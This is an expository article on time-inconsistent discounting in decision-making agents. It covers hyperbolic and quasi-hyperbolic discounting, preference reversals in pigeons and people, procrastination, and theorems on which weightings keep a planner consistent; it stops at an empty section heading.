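# Time-inconsistent valuation in trained decision agents: preference reversals, short-sighted choice, detection and correction

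## What it means for an agent to value rewards inconsistently over time

An *agent*, meaning a person, animal or program that makes choices, is time-inconsistent if its ranking of plans changes merely because time passes. It judges one plan best today and another best next week, although it has learned nothing new and the same options are still open. Economists also call this dynamic inconsistency. It results from how the agent weighs a reward against the wait for it. Economists described the property in people in the 1950s, and psychologists later produced it in pigeons, using grain as the reward. The same arithmetic applies to a computer program that chooses actions by adding up the rewards it expects from them.

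### Rewards, policies and discounting

This section uses terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its choices through trial and reward. At each time step, the agent is in some *state*, which includes everything about its situation that affects what can happen next, and it picks an *action*. The action brings a *reward*, a number that is positive for a gain and negative for a loss, and moves the agent to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. A *policy* is a rule for picking actions. A *stationary* policy uses only the current state, while a *time-dependent* policy also uses the time elapsed since the start.

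To compare policies, the agent needs a single number for a whole stream of rewards. It gets one by weighting each reward according to its delay. The *discount function* d(t) is the weight the agent gives to a reward t steps away, with d(0) = 1, and the weighted sum is the *discounted return*:

G = d(0)·r₀ + d(1)·r₁ + d(2)·r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The *value function* is the agent's estimate of the discounted return it will collect from a given state. In the formula, t counts from the present, so when the agent repeats the calculation at the next step, every future reward is one step closer and takes a new weight.

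Most of the literature uses one of three discount functions. *Exponential* discounting gives a reward t steps away the weight d(t) = γ^t, with γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. Each further step of delay multiplies the weight by γ, so a reward loses the same fraction of its weight between today and tomorrow as between day 30 and day 31. This is the usual choice in reinforcement learning, where it is also called geometric discounting.

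*Hyperbolic* discounting sets d(t) = 1/(1 + κt), where κ (kappa) controls the steepness. The weight falls quickly at first and more slowly later. With κ = 0.2 per day, the first day of delay removes a sixth of a reward's weight, and the thirty-first day removes less than 3% of what remains.

*Quasi-hyperbolic* discounting multiplies the exponential discount on every non-immediate reward by an extra factor σ (sigma), between 0 and 1, so that d(0) = 1 and d(t) = σγ^t from t = 1 onwards. The weights drop sharply after the immediate reward, then decline exponentially. Economists like this form because it is almost as convenient as the exponential formula.

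### A preference reversal in numbers

Suppose an agent that discounts hyperbolically with κ = 0.2 per day can have $100 today or $110 tomorrow. Tomorrow's $110 is worth 110/1.2 = 91.7 to it now, so it takes the $100. If the choice is instead between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days, the $100 is worth 100/7 = 14.3 now and the $110 is worth 110/7.2 = 15.3, so the agent prefers to wait the extra day. But after 30 days, that choice is between $100 today and $110 tomorrow, and the agent takes the $100 it had planned to pass up.

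This is a *preference reversal*, in which the agent chooses the larger-later option when both options are distant and the smaller-sooner option when both are near. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) uses the same sums with a steeper curve, κ = 1, and gets the same switch. For these sums, the switch point, where the two options tie, comes when the $100 is 10 − 1/κ days away. That is five days for κ = 0.2, when both options are worth 50, and nine days for κ = 1.

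It helps to put the three discount functions side by side, with parameters that make them agree almost exactly about tomorrow.

| Present value of | $100 today | $110 tomorrow | $100 in 30 days | $110 in 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 5/6 | 100 | 91.7 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.2 | 100 | 91.7 | 14.3 | 15.3 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, σ = 0.85, γ = 0.98 | 100 | 91.6 | 46.4 | 50.0 |

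All three agents take the $100 today. The exponential agent also takes the earlier $100 when the choice is a month away, though it then values either sum at less than half a dollar. It is extremely impatient, but its preference never reverses. The other two agents value next month's rewards far more, and both reverse their preference as the $100 approaches. The hyperbolic agent switches five days ahead, while the quasi-hyperbolic agent switches only when the $100 becomes immediate.

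### Strotz's question

Economists had long written about people who give the future too little weight. In *Specious Reward*, Ainslie (1975) collected their explanations, which ranged from a defect of will to a poor ability to imagine distant goals. He quoted W. S. Jevons, who thought that a future pleasure should affect us equally however distant it is, but that no human mind is perfect enough for this. These writers were concerned with how little a delayed pleasure counts. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, Strotz (1955) asked instead whether a person who makes the best plan, given how they weigh present and future rewards today, will follow it if everything turns out as expected.

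In Strotz's model, a consumer has a fixed stock to use up over a fixed period, with no risk or uncertainty. At the start, the consumer plans to spread the stock so that the discounted benefit of one more unit is equal at every date. Later, the consumer reconsiders how to divide what remains. The budget and the pleasure that goods would bring at each date have not changed, but the discount weights are now measured from the later date. As a result, the best division now generally differs from the rest of the original plan.

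The result depends on the weights being tied to distance from the present rather than to the date itself. Strotz used the example of a glass of champagne next 26 September, which he might care about because the day is near or because it is his birthday. His birthday matters just as much in June as in August, so a weight based on it gives him no reason to revise a plan. But a weight based on nearness grows as the day approaches, and it can grow faster than the weights on other days. Strotz proved that exponential discounting, his "harmony case", is the only distance-based scheme that avoids this problem. *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) extended the result to agents whose discount function changes with their age.

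Strotz relied on everyday examples rather than experiments: the resolution to start saving next month, the furlough that the United States Army gave volunteers from the day they enlisted, and the Christmas savings clubs that people joined despite poor returns. He called it a "supposition" that most people are born discounting steeply over short delays and less steeply over longer ones, and that they learn to override this tendency. The direct evidence for such discounting came from studies of animals.

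### The pigeons

In *Commitment, choice and self-control* (Rachlin and Green, 1972), pigeons chose between two seconds of access to grain immediately and four seconds of access after a four-second wait. They always took the smaller, immediate portion. The experiment then added a decision some seconds earlier, when the birds could either keep this choice or commit to the larger, delayed portion. If the earlier decision came shortly before the choice, the birds kept the choice and then took the smaller portion. With a longer gap, they committed to the larger one.

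In *Impulse control in pigeons*, Ainslie (1974) gave ten pigeons a way to restrict their own later choices. Most of them pecked for a small immediate reward on more than 95% of trials, although waiting would have earned a larger one. Pecking a differently coloured key earlier in the trial prevented the small-reward option from appearing. Three of the ten birds consistently pecked this earlier key, but not when it lacked that effect, so their pecking is hard to explain as a liking for the key itself. According to Ainslie's *Annotated Bibliography*, the result only implied a temporary preference, and the direct demonstration of preference reversal came seven years later, although popular accounts often date the discovery to this experiment.

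In *Preference reversal and delayed reinforcement*, Ainslie and Herrnstein (1981) gave six pigeons a choice between two keys. One brought two seconds of grain after a delay of D seconds, and the other brought four seconds of grain after D + 4 seconds, so raising D delayed both portions equally. Every trial lasted 60 seconds whatever the bird did, so choosing the small portion did not bring the next meal any sooner, and a bird that kept choosing it got less grain overall. When D was 0.01 seconds, all six birds preferred the small portion. As D rose towards 12 seconds, all six switched to the large one, each before D reached 8 seconds.

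The experiment ran for 320 sessions over eleven months, and preferences were stable within each condition, but it included only six birds. When D returned to its starting value at the end, four birds went back to the small portion and two kept choosing the large one on every trial. One of these two had gone through the delays in rising order and the other in falling order, so order alone does not explain their choices. Months of waiting may have taught them to wait. The experiment also compared choices made weeks apart under different conditions, so it does not show a bird abandoning a choice midway through a trial. Rachlin and Green's experiment comes closer to showing this, because the same birds that ruled out the small portion in advance took it when it was immediately available.

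### Naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents

What an agent with an inconsistent discount function will do depends on that function, on what the agent believes about its later choices, and on whether it can constrain those choices in advance. Researchers treat the agent at each time step as a separate *self* with its own discount weights, and use three types of agent that go back to Strotz's paper.

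- A *naive* agent re-plans at each step as if its later selves would follow the plan.
- A *sophisticated* agent predicts its later selves' choices and plans around them.
- A *precommitted* agent carries out the plan that was best by its weights at the start.

*Time-consistent stopping under decreasing impatience* (2015) applies the same division to deciding when to stop a random process, and notes that precommitment requires a mechanism that forces later selves to comply. Strotz's epigraph was the passage of the *Odyssey* in which Odysseus orders his crew to tie him up and tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

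In a computer model, naive and sophisticated agents can differ only in the delay they use to simulate their future choices. Evans and colleagues wrote the expected utility of an action as its immediate utility divided by 1 + kd, plus the expected utility of whatever the agent does next, where d is the delay and k corresponds to κ. To evaluate an action, the agent must therefore simulate its own next choice. The naive agent simulates it with a delay of d + 1, so its imagined future self ranks the options as its present self does, while the sophisticated agent uses a delay of 0. Both agents use a delay of 0 when they act, so only the sophisticated agent predicts itself correctly.

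Evans and colleagues illustrate time-inconsistent valuation with two diners. Alice is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee that her preferences will change. She takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, which passes a doughnut shop, and goes into the shop when she reaches it. Beth has similar preferences and the same discount curve, but she foresees that she would go in too, so she takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

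### A task that is always better left until the next step

Temptation is one way for inconsistency to do damage, and delay is another. Take an agent that can do a certain task once, at any step it likes. The task costs 4 at the step when the agent does it and pays 9 one step later. The agent discounts hyperbolically with κ = 1, so d(t) = 1/(1 + t). If it does the task after n steps, the cost is n steps away and the payment n + 1 steps away, and the value of the plan, seen from now, is

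−4/(1 + n) + 9/(2 + n).

The table lists this value for the first nine choices of n, next to the value for an exponential agent with γ = 0.5. Both the exponential and the hyperbolic agent give a reward one step away a weight of one half.

| Steps until the agent does the task (n) | Value, hyperbolic (κ = 1) | Value, exponential (γ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.13 |
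| 3 | 0.8 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.62 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.002 |

To the hyperbolic agent, doing the task now is worth 0.5 and doing it at the next step is worth 1, because a one-step delay halves the weighted cost, from 4 to 2, but reduces the weighted payment by only a third, from 4.5 to 3. The naive agent therefore plans to act at the next step. When that step arrives, the same values apply, and it plans to wait one more step. Without a deadline, it never does the task and collects 0, even though at every step it values its plan at 1. With a deadline, it would do the task at the last permitted step, when the choice is between 0.5 and nothing.

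The exponential agent has no such trouble. Its value for the plan is γ^n × (9γ − 4), where delay multiplies cost and payment alike by the same factor. If γ exceeds 4/9, the bracket is positive, waiting only shrinks it, and the agent acts at once. If γ is below 4/9, the bracket is negative and the agent never acts, nor does it ever plan to. (A precommitted hyperbolic agent would act at step 1, as planned, while a sophisticated one has to work out first which of its later selves would act.)

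Strotz called this pattern the "mañana effect". In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin modelled a person who must do an activity exactly once, and found that naive people procrastinate when the cost is immediate and act too soon when the reward is immediate. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes the same pattern in a planning program that could stay with a small instant reward or leave to collect a delayed one. With hyperbolic discounting at κ = 1.8, the program repeatedly planned to stay for one more step and then leave, "eternally procrastinating".

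Pigeons also put off work. In *Procrastination by pigeons*, Mazur (1996) let birds choose between a work requirement that came soon and a larger one that came later, and they sometimes chose the later one even when it was at least four times as large. Mazur interpreted this to mean that delay weakens the effect of required work much as it weakens the effect of a reward, as the task example assumes. The choice is not itself a preference reversal, though, because a sufficiently impatient exponential agent would also choose a larger job later and would not change its mind as time passed.

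The naive agent's mistake is its false belief, renewed at each step, that its next self will carry out the plan. Because of this belief, the agent never does the task, even though every one of its selves values doing it immediately at 0.5 and never doing it at 0. The disagreement between selves does not seem to be a mistake in itself. Strotz saw nothing "patently irrational" in a person whose best plan changes with time, and thought it would be irrational to obey an old plan only because it used to be optimal, which seems right.

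### Short-sightedness, preference reversal and time inconsistency

Myopia and inconsistency, which appear together in Strotz's title, are different properties, though discussions of impatience often conflate them. A myopic, or *short-sighted*, agent gives so little weight to delayed rewards that it passes over better long-run options. An exponential agent with γ = 0.4 is short-sighted in the task. It values acting now at −4 + 3.6 = −0.4 and so forgoes an undiscounted gain of 5, but its selves at different times all agree on this choice, so none abandons an earlier plan. Newall and Peacey (2026) make the same point about people in *It will be worth it, in the end*: someone who steadily prefers to have things now, and applies that preference evenly to all future periods, is fully consistent.

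This agent and the naive hyperbolic agent both leave the task undone at every step, so they look identical from outside. They differ only in their plans. The naive hyperbolic agent always intends to do the task at the next step, while this agent never intends to do it. A record of bad long-run choices is therefore not evidence of inconsistency without some information about what the agent planned.

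An agent can be inconsistent without being especially impatient. Strotz credited a colleague, Mr. Thore, with observing that an inconsistent spendthrift might behave more conservatively than a consistent planner who discounts more heavily. This happens in the money example, where the hyperbolic agent reverses its preference but gives a reward 30 days away about 34 times the weight that the exponential agent does.

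Preference reversal and time inconsistency are more closely related, but they are also distinct. A reversal is a pattern in choices between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. Time inconsistency is a property of how the agent ranks whole plans as time passes, and it may not show up in a given pair of options. For example, a hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.05 per day always prefers $110 to $100 a day earlier, because even when the $100 is available immediately, tomorrow's $110 is worth $104.80 to it. If the later reward is $104 instead of $110, the agent prefers the $104 when both rewards are far enough away but switches to the $100 when it is available immediately. The planning program of 2017 behaved consistently at every measured value of κ except 1.8, which its developers found somewhat surprising. This may be because its environment held only a few options, and most values of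 κ would not cause a reversal between them.

Asking both questions on the same day can make a consistent agent look inconsistent. A tenant whose rent is due tonight may well prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. If the rent is the only reason, the tenant will still prefer the $110 when day 30 comes, and so has been consistent. As in Strotz's birthday example, the extra weight is attached to a particular date. Establishing inconsistency requires offering the same agent the same pair again after the wait, and ruling out that it has learned something in the meantime. Ainslie and Herrnstein's design avoids the difficulty differently, by giving birds the same delays day after day so that no particular date could have been special.

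Even a genuine reversal need not come from hyperbolic discounting. Newall and Peacey propose that people discount consistently but only as far ahead as they can mentally simulate, and ignore anything later. They also assume that simulating a stretch of time takes more attention when it is near than when it is far off. Together, these assumptions produce reversals. The remedy would then be to think further ahead, rather than to bind oneself in advance, as is recommended for hyperbolic discounting. Their paper is theoretical and does not test its predictions.

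## Which ways of discounting keep an agent consistent

Strotz proved that exponential discounting is the only consistent scheme for an agent whose weights depend only on delay. Other agents' weights may also depend on their age, since people may become more patient as they get older and a program may know when its run will end. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter let the agent use a different set of weights at each age and found a condition for consistency that covers these cases too.

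### One list of weights for each age

The agent acts at steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, and its age is the number of the current step. At age k, it gives weight w_k(t) to a reward arriving at date t, for each date from k onwards. The weights at age 5 need not resemble those at age 4. Discounting by delay is the special case w_k(t) = d(t − k), in which the same list of weights shifts forward one date at each step.

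At each age, the agent finds the plan that is best by its current list. Lattimore and Hutter call its weights time-consistent if the current list and all earlier lists lead to the same action in every environment and at every point the agent might reach. The planning program with hyperbolic weights changed its plans at only one of the values of κ that its developers tried, but its weights are inconsistent by this definition at all of them, because for each value some environment would produce a reversal.

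The definition also requires a best plan to exist. To guarantee one, Lattimore and Hutter assume that the agent has finitely many actions and observations, that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that the discounted value of the far future approaches zero.

### Why the weights must stay in proportion

Under their theorem, the agent is time-consistent exactly when there is, for every age k, a positive number α_k such that

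w_k(t) = α_k · w_1(t) for every date t from k onwards.

As the agent ages, its weights on the remaining dates may all rise or fall together, but the proportions between them must not change.

Proportional weights are enough to keep an agent consistent. The value of a plan is a weighted sum of rewards, so multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number and leaves their order unchanged.

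To prove the converse, that a consistent agent must have proportional weights, Lattimore and Hutter use an environment with only two plans. One brings a reward r₁ at date t₁ and the other a reward r₂ at a later date t₂. They choose the rewards so that the agent is exactly indifferent at age 1, which means that w_1(t₁)·r₁ = w_1(t₂)·r₂. A consistent agent must still be indifferent at age k, so the ratio of its weights on the two dates must be what it was at age 1. Repeating the argument for the next pair of dates, and the next, ties the whole list together with a single factor α_k. (A date with zero weight at age 1 must also have zero weight later.)

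If the ratio did change between two ages, the agent would reverse its preference between any two rewards whose own ratio lay between the two values. This happened with the $100 on day 30 and the $110 on day 31. For the hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.2, the weight on day 31 is 0.972 of the weight on day 30 when viewed from day 0, but only 0.833 of it when day 30 arrives. The agent prefers to wait only if this fraction exceeds 100/110, or 0.909, so it favors the $110 on day 0 and the $100 on day 30.

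### Exponential discounting and the alternatives

Strotz's result follows from the theorem. If the weights depend only on delay, then w_1(t) = d(t − 1) and w_2(t) = d(t − 2), so the theorem requires d(t − 2) = α₂ · d(t − 1) for every t from 2 onwards. Each weight is therefore the previous one divided by α₂. With d(0) = 1, the only function of delay that keeps the agent consistent is d(n) = γ^n, where γ = 1/α₂.

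Writers often omit the condition that weights depend only on delay. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (2019), for example, claims that almost all other types of discounting fail to give time-consistent preferences. This is true under that condition but not in general. An agent can start at age 1 with any list of weights, one for each time step, and stay consistent by using that same list for the rest of its life, because every α_k is then 1. Every consistent scheme has this form, apart from rescaling, so there are as many of them as there are lists of weights.

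*Fixed-lifetime* discounting is the simplest example. The agent gives full weight to every reward up to some final date m and none to anything later. It never changes its plans, because the final date stays fixed as time passes. However, someone has to know the agent's lifetime in advance.

*Power* discounting is more interesting. Here w_k(t) = t^(−β), with β greater than 1, and t counts from the start of the agent's life. To see how such an agent looks at the future, divide its weights by the weight on the present step. A reward n steps ahead of an agent aged k then has the relative weight

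(1 + n/k)^(−β).

This is the hyperbolic formula with κ = 1/k, raised to the power β. At any single moment, a power discounter therefore has the same weights as a (generalised) hyperbolic discounter. But its κ falls as it ages, at exactly the rate that keeps the ratios between the weights of different dates constant. With β = 2, a reward loses half its weight at a delay of 41% of the agent's age, which is about 4 steps at age 10 and 41 steps at age 100. The agent becomes more far-sighted without ever reversing a plan, because the relative weight it gives dates 100 and 101 is the same at age 1 as at age 100.

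*Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* recommends power discounting because nobody has to choose a horizon for the agent. In practice, the weights t^(−β) became so small at high ages that the program's search, which adds a bonus for trying rarely used actions, could no longer separate good actions from bad ones by their values. The developers lowered the bonus and ran 100,000 simulations per decision instead of 10,000. Another possible remedy is to multiply the whole list of weights by k^β at each age k, which would keep the numbers at a normal size and, by the theorem, leave the best plan unchanged.

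Exponential discounting does not guarantee consistency either if the discount factor changes. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) studies such agents. Their consistency depends on whether the factor changes with the agent's age or with the date of the reward. Suppose an agent discounts the entire future with γ = 0.5 at age 1 and γ = 0.9 at age 2, and is offered 0.7 at date 2 or 1 at date 3. At age 1 it prefers the earlier reward, by 0.35 to 0.25, but at age 2 it prefers the later one, by 0.9 to 0.7. This time the reversal is towards patience, and it happens even though the agent discounts exponentially at both ages. If the factors are instead tied to dates, a reward loses half its weight between dates 1 and 2 and a tenth of the remainder between dates 2 and 3. The agent then prefers the later reward at both ages, by 0.45 to 0.35 at age 1 and by 0.9 to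 0.7 at age 2.

### An agent that always looks two steps ahead

A program that plans by searching through possible futures usually has to stop at some depth. If it always stops at the same depth, its planning horizon moves forward with each step it takes. Lattimore and Hutter use a minimal version of this agent to show how bad the results of inconsistent weights can be. It gives weight 1 to the present step and the next one, and 0 to all later steps.

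At each step the agent can either collect a reward, after which it can gain nothing more, or move on and receive nothing. The reward is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3, and so on, always growing but never reaching 1. At step 1 the agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and moves on. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and moves on again, and it continues this way forever without collecting anything.

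An exponential agent with γ = 0.9 values collecting at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4 at 0.5, 0.6, 0.608 and 0.583, so it waits until step 3 and then takes the 3/4. A fixed-lifetime agent with a final date of 10 collects at step 10 and gets 10/11. It uses the same all-or-nothing weights as the two-step agent, except that its cut-off does not move.

Looking further ahead does not help here. An agent that looks 1,000 steps ahead and weights each step equally always finds the best reward at the last step it considers, so it keeps postponing like the two-step agent. An agent that counts only the present step's reward takes the reward of 1/2 immediately, so it does better than both.

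Lattimore and Hutter note that many programs use a constant horizon, especially game-playing programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead. They think serious trouble is rare in practice because few games have rewards arranged like this. That seems plausible for games, where a win is worth about the same whenever it comes. The argument is weaker for a program that decides when to stop improving something, because the reward for stopping often grows with each further step.

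### What nearly consistent weights can cost

Few programs keep their weights exactly in proportion. They round numbers, and they cut off the search. Lattimore and Hutter therefore also bounded the damage. They define the agent's *regret* by taking the value of the best plan, measured by the weights at age 1, and subtracting the value, by those same weights, of what the agent actually does when it follows its current list at each age. The distance D(j, k) between two lists is the sum of the absolute differences between their weights, over the dates that still lie ahead at both ages. Then

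regret ≤ ε + D(1, T) + D(1, 2) + D(2, 3) + … + D(T − 1, T),

where T is the date by which the best plan has an expected value of at most ε left to collect. The idea is that rewards never exceed 1, so two lists at a distance D cannot disagree by more than D about the value of any plan. If successive lists hardly differ, the agent's later selves cannot stray far from what its first self wanted.

The bound is useful only if the lists are on a common scale. Exponential weights written as γ^t, with t counted from a fixed date, are identical at every age, so all the distances are 0. If the same weights are written as γ^(t − k), they start again from 1 at each age, and every list is at a distance of 1 from the next. This makes the bound useless, even though the agent's behavior is the same.

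On a common scale, rounding errors are negligible. If γ = 0.99 and the program recomputes its weights at each step, with an error of up to one part in ten million in each weight, the distances add up to about 0.002, whereas a perfect stream of rewards would be worth 99.

When an agent's search has a cut-off, the bound on its loss from changing plans depends on the search depth and the discount factor. For exponential weights with γ = 0.9, a 10-step search gives a bound of 4.1 out of a possible 5.9, which guarantees very little. The bound falls to 0.09 out of about 9 at 50 steps, and to below 0.001 at 100. A more patient agent needs a much deeper search. With γ = 0.99, the bound guarantees nothing at 50 steps and is still 1.3 at 500. These figures exclude any loss from ignoring everything beyond the cut-off. The bound doesn't decline in this way for the two-step agent, which doesn't discount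 within its window, because at every step a date that had no weight gets a full weight of 1.

A bound describes the worst case, and an actual program may do much better. In the planning experiments of 2017, the program searched only 10 steps ahead, and the developers tried values of γ from 0.1 to 1. They counted an action as inconsistent if it differed from the plan made one step earlier, and found no such action at any value. Only the later steps of the recorded plans changed. With γ of 0.6 or more, the program sometimes planned to leave the path to the large reward after collecting it once, because the next reward fell outside the 10-step window. It removed this step from the plan as the window moved forward. These revisions never changed the program's next action, so they did not reduce the reward it collected.

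Lattimore and Hutter also showed that their bound cannot be improved by much. In their example, the agent gives the same small weight δ to every future date up to a final one and no weight to the present. It plans to settle and collect a reward at each step from then on. But because it ignores the present step, it always slightly prefers to settle one step later, so it keeps moving and ends up with a single reward. Each list is only δ away from the next, yet the regret comes close to δ times the number of steps, which is nearly everything the first plan was worth. A small distance between lists is therefore reassuring only if it is small compared with the total value at stake.

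Lattimore and Hutter proved that an equilibrium policy always exists for agents whose discount weights are far from consistent, though there may be several and they may differ in value.

### An unknown risk of losing the reward

One common reason for discounting is that a promised reward may never arrive, for example because the agent dies or the promise is broken. The *hazard rate* λ is the chance per unit of time of losing the reward, given that it has not yet been lost. If λ is constant and known, the reward survives for a time t with probability e^(−λt), and weighting the reward by this probability is exponential discounting.

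Now suppose that λ is constant but the agent does not know it. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, proposed uncertainty about risk as an explanation for the hyperbolic curves found in experiments. The usual version describes the agent's initial beliefs about λ with a Gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α₀ − 1) · e^(−β₀λ) and whose mean is α₀/β₀. To find the expected survival probability, the agent averages e^(−λt) over these beliefs. Multiplying the density by e^(−λt) only changes β₀ to β₀ + t in the exponent, so the average is easy to work out:

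S(t) = (β₀/(β₀ + t))^α₀ = 1/(1 + t/β₀)^α₀.

With α₀ = 1, this is the hyperbolic discount function with κ = 1/β₀. Averaging exponential curves gives a hyperbola because the steep curves soon drop to nearly zero, so the shallow ones make up most of the average at long delays.

Tannira and Bettencourt (2026), in *Why wait?*, derive the same formula and note that it approaches exponential discounting as the shape parameter (α₀ here) goes to infinity with the mean held fixed, because the agent is then in effect certain of the risk. The amount of uncertainty greatly affects the weight of distant rewards. With a mean risk of 0.2 per day, a reward 30 days away has a weight of 0.143 if α₀ = 1, 0.019 if α₀ = 5, and 0.002 if the agent knows the risk exactly.

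If the reward is still available after a time t, the agent has learned something, because a high risk would probably have destroyed it by then. Bayes' rule changes the agent's beliefs to a Gamma distribution with parameters α₀ and β₀ + t, so its estimate of the risk falls to

α₀/(β₀ + t).

With α₀ = 1 and β₀ = 5 days, this agent has the same weights as the hyperbolic agent with κ = 0.2. On day 0 it, too, takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow but prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30. On day 30, if both sums are still on offer, its estimate of the risk has fallen from 20% to under 3% per day. The next day's $110 is now worth 110 × 35/36 = $106.94 to it, so it waits, as it had planned.

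| Weight on day 31 as a fraction of the weight on day 30 | From day 0 | From day 30 | What the agent does on day 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 5/6 | 0.833 | 0.833 | takes the $100, as planned |
| Hyperbolic, κ = 0.2 | 0.972 | 0.833 | takes the $100, against its plan |
| Unknown risk, α₀ = 1, β₀ = 5 | 0.972 | 0.972 | waits for the $110, as planned |

The theorem explains the last row. At time t, the agent weights a later date τ by the probability of surviving until τ given survival until t, which is S(τ)/S(t). This is the original weight S(τ) times 1/S(t), which is the same for every remaining date. The argument doesn't depend on the Gamma distribution, so any agent that discounts purely for the risk of loss, and conditions on having survived, is consistent. In the Gamma case, S(τ)/S(t) equals ((β₀ + t)/(β₀ + τ))^α₀, which is power discounting with time measured from β₀ before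 the agent's start.

Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, build a learning algorithm on these weights. They prove that an endless stream of rewards has a finite value only if α₀ exceeds 1, a condition the plain hyperbola does not satisfy. They also say that under any discount function other than the exponential, preferences among options "may change" with time. With their own weights, preferences can change only among options set at fixed delays from the moment of choice. An agent that would not wait a day at the start may be willing to on day 30, but its ranking of two rewards with fixed dates stays the same.

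In *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005), Dasgupta and Maskin point out that Sozou's model therefore cannot explain why people go back on their plans. They take O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of someone who decides in February to spend seven hours on a tax return on 1 April rather than eight hours on 15 April, then postpones it when 1 April comes. If the person had discounted the later date only because the task might disappear, its survival until 1 April should have lowered the estimated risk. Dasgupta and Maskin conclude that the person should be even more determined not to postpone. That seems slightly too strong, because if a single event, such as the repeal of the tax, would cancel the task on both dates, the relative weight and ranking of the two dates stay the same.

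They distinguish two comparisons that are both called hyperbolic discounting. Sozou compares two separate choices, one with short delays and one with long delays, while Strotz considers a single choice viewed at two different times. In the pigeon experiments, an unknown risk of loss could produce the switch that Ainslie and Herrnstein found between separate conditions, but not the change of mind within a trial that Rachlin and Green's experiment suggests.

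Dasgupta and Maskin's own explanation depends on rewards that might arrive early. Suppose a bird can watch either a raspberry bush, where the fruit is worth 1 and should ripen on day 5, or a blackberry bush, where it is worth 1.25 and should ripen on day 10. Each fruit has a probability density of 0.08 per day of ripening before its date, and a hazard rate of 0.1 per day of being eaten by crows first. At the start, the blackberries are worth 0.72 and the raspberries 0.68. If neither has ripened by day 5, the blackberries are worth 0.91 and the raspberries, now due, are worth 1, so the bird does better by switching to the raspberries. Its preference has reversed, but only because it learned that the fruit did not ripen early, so it is consistent by the definition used here.

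### Stationarity, time invariance and time consistency

The agent with an unknown risk looks like a hyperbolic discounter when it answers questions on a single day, but it keeps to its plans. Halevy's *Time Consistency* (2015) supplied the terms for describing this difference by separating three properties of an agent's choices between dated payments.

- *Stationarity*: on any given day, adding the same delay to both payments does not change the agent's ranking of them.
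- *Time invariance*: the ranking depends on how far away the payments are, whatever the date on which the agent makes the comparison.
- *Time consistency*: the ranking of two payments with fixed dates does not change as time passes.

Any two of these properties imply the third. For example, suppose an agent is time consistent and time invariant, and on day 0 it prefers $110 on day 31 to $100 on day 30. When day 30 arrives, it will still prefer to wait a day for the $110, because it is time consistent. Because it is time invariant, it must also prefer $110 on day 1 to $100 on day 0 when asked on day 0. So adding 30 days to both dates doesn't change its preference on day 0, which is stationarity.

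An agent that is not stationary must therefore lack at least one of the other two properties. The hyperbolic discounter applies the same curve every day, so it is time-invariant and cannot be consistent. The agent with an unknown risk lacks time invariance instead. It answers the question about today and tomorrow differently on day 30 than on day 0, because by then it has evidence that the risk is low. If it returned to its original beliefs each day, which could be reasonable if every day brought a new promise from a stranger, it would treat each day's offers exactly as a hyperbolic discounter does.

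| Agent | Stationary | Time-invariant | Time-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, constant γ | yes | yes | yes |
| Hyperbolic or quasi-hyperbolic, by delay | no | yes | no |
| Constant two-step horizon | no | yes | no |
| Exponential, with a new γ for the whole future at each age | yes | no | no |
| Fixed lifetime, or power discounting by age | no | no | yes |
| Unknown risk, updated on survival | no | no | yes |

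Strotz assumed time invariance by making weights depend only on delay, and showed that consistency then requires stationarity. Without that assumption, a lack of stationarity is not a defect. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. There is no obvious reason why a day's delay should matter equally however far in the future it falls.

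Much of the evidence for preference reversals in people concerns only stationarity. Sharma and Khan (2021), in *Intertemporal preference reversals are associated with early activation of insula*, offered 24 people choices between smaller-sooner and larger-later sums. They chose the smaller sum 61% of the time when it was available immediately, but only 28% of the time when both sums were delayed by the same additional time. The participants made all their choices on one occasion. As Sharma and Khan acknowledge, such a static reversal implies a reversal over time only if preferences are time-invariant.

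Halevy tested the three properties together, using first-year students at the University of British Columbia. In week 0, they chose between $100 immediately and various sums a week later, and also between $100 in week 4 and various sums in week 5. In week 4, they made the choice between weeks 4 and 5 again. For each choice, Halevy recorded the smallest later sum a student would wait for. Of 117 students, 56 were consistent, giving the same answer about weeks 4 and 5 both times, but 15 of those 56 were not stationary. Among the 61 inconsistent students, 25 were stationary, so questions asked on a single day would not have revealed their inconsistency. Only three students showed the exact pattern of a hyperbolic discounter, with the same impatience about immediate money in both weeks and less impatience about distant money. In a second version of the experiment, five out of 59 did.

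These counts depend on exact matches, so one careless answer could move a student from one group to another. Treating answers within a dollar of each other as equal raises the consistent share from 48% to 60%, but leaves the number of hyperbolic discounters at three. Some of the inconsistent students may also have had good reasons to change their minds. Halevy suggests that unexpected shortages of cash explain part of the result, and 25 students did refuse every later sum in at least one of the two choices that involved immediate money. A student who unexpectedly runs out of money in week 4 has learned something new, so is not time-inconsistent in the sense used here, but Halevy's method counts that student as inconsistent.

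## How reversals arise in agents built from consistent parts

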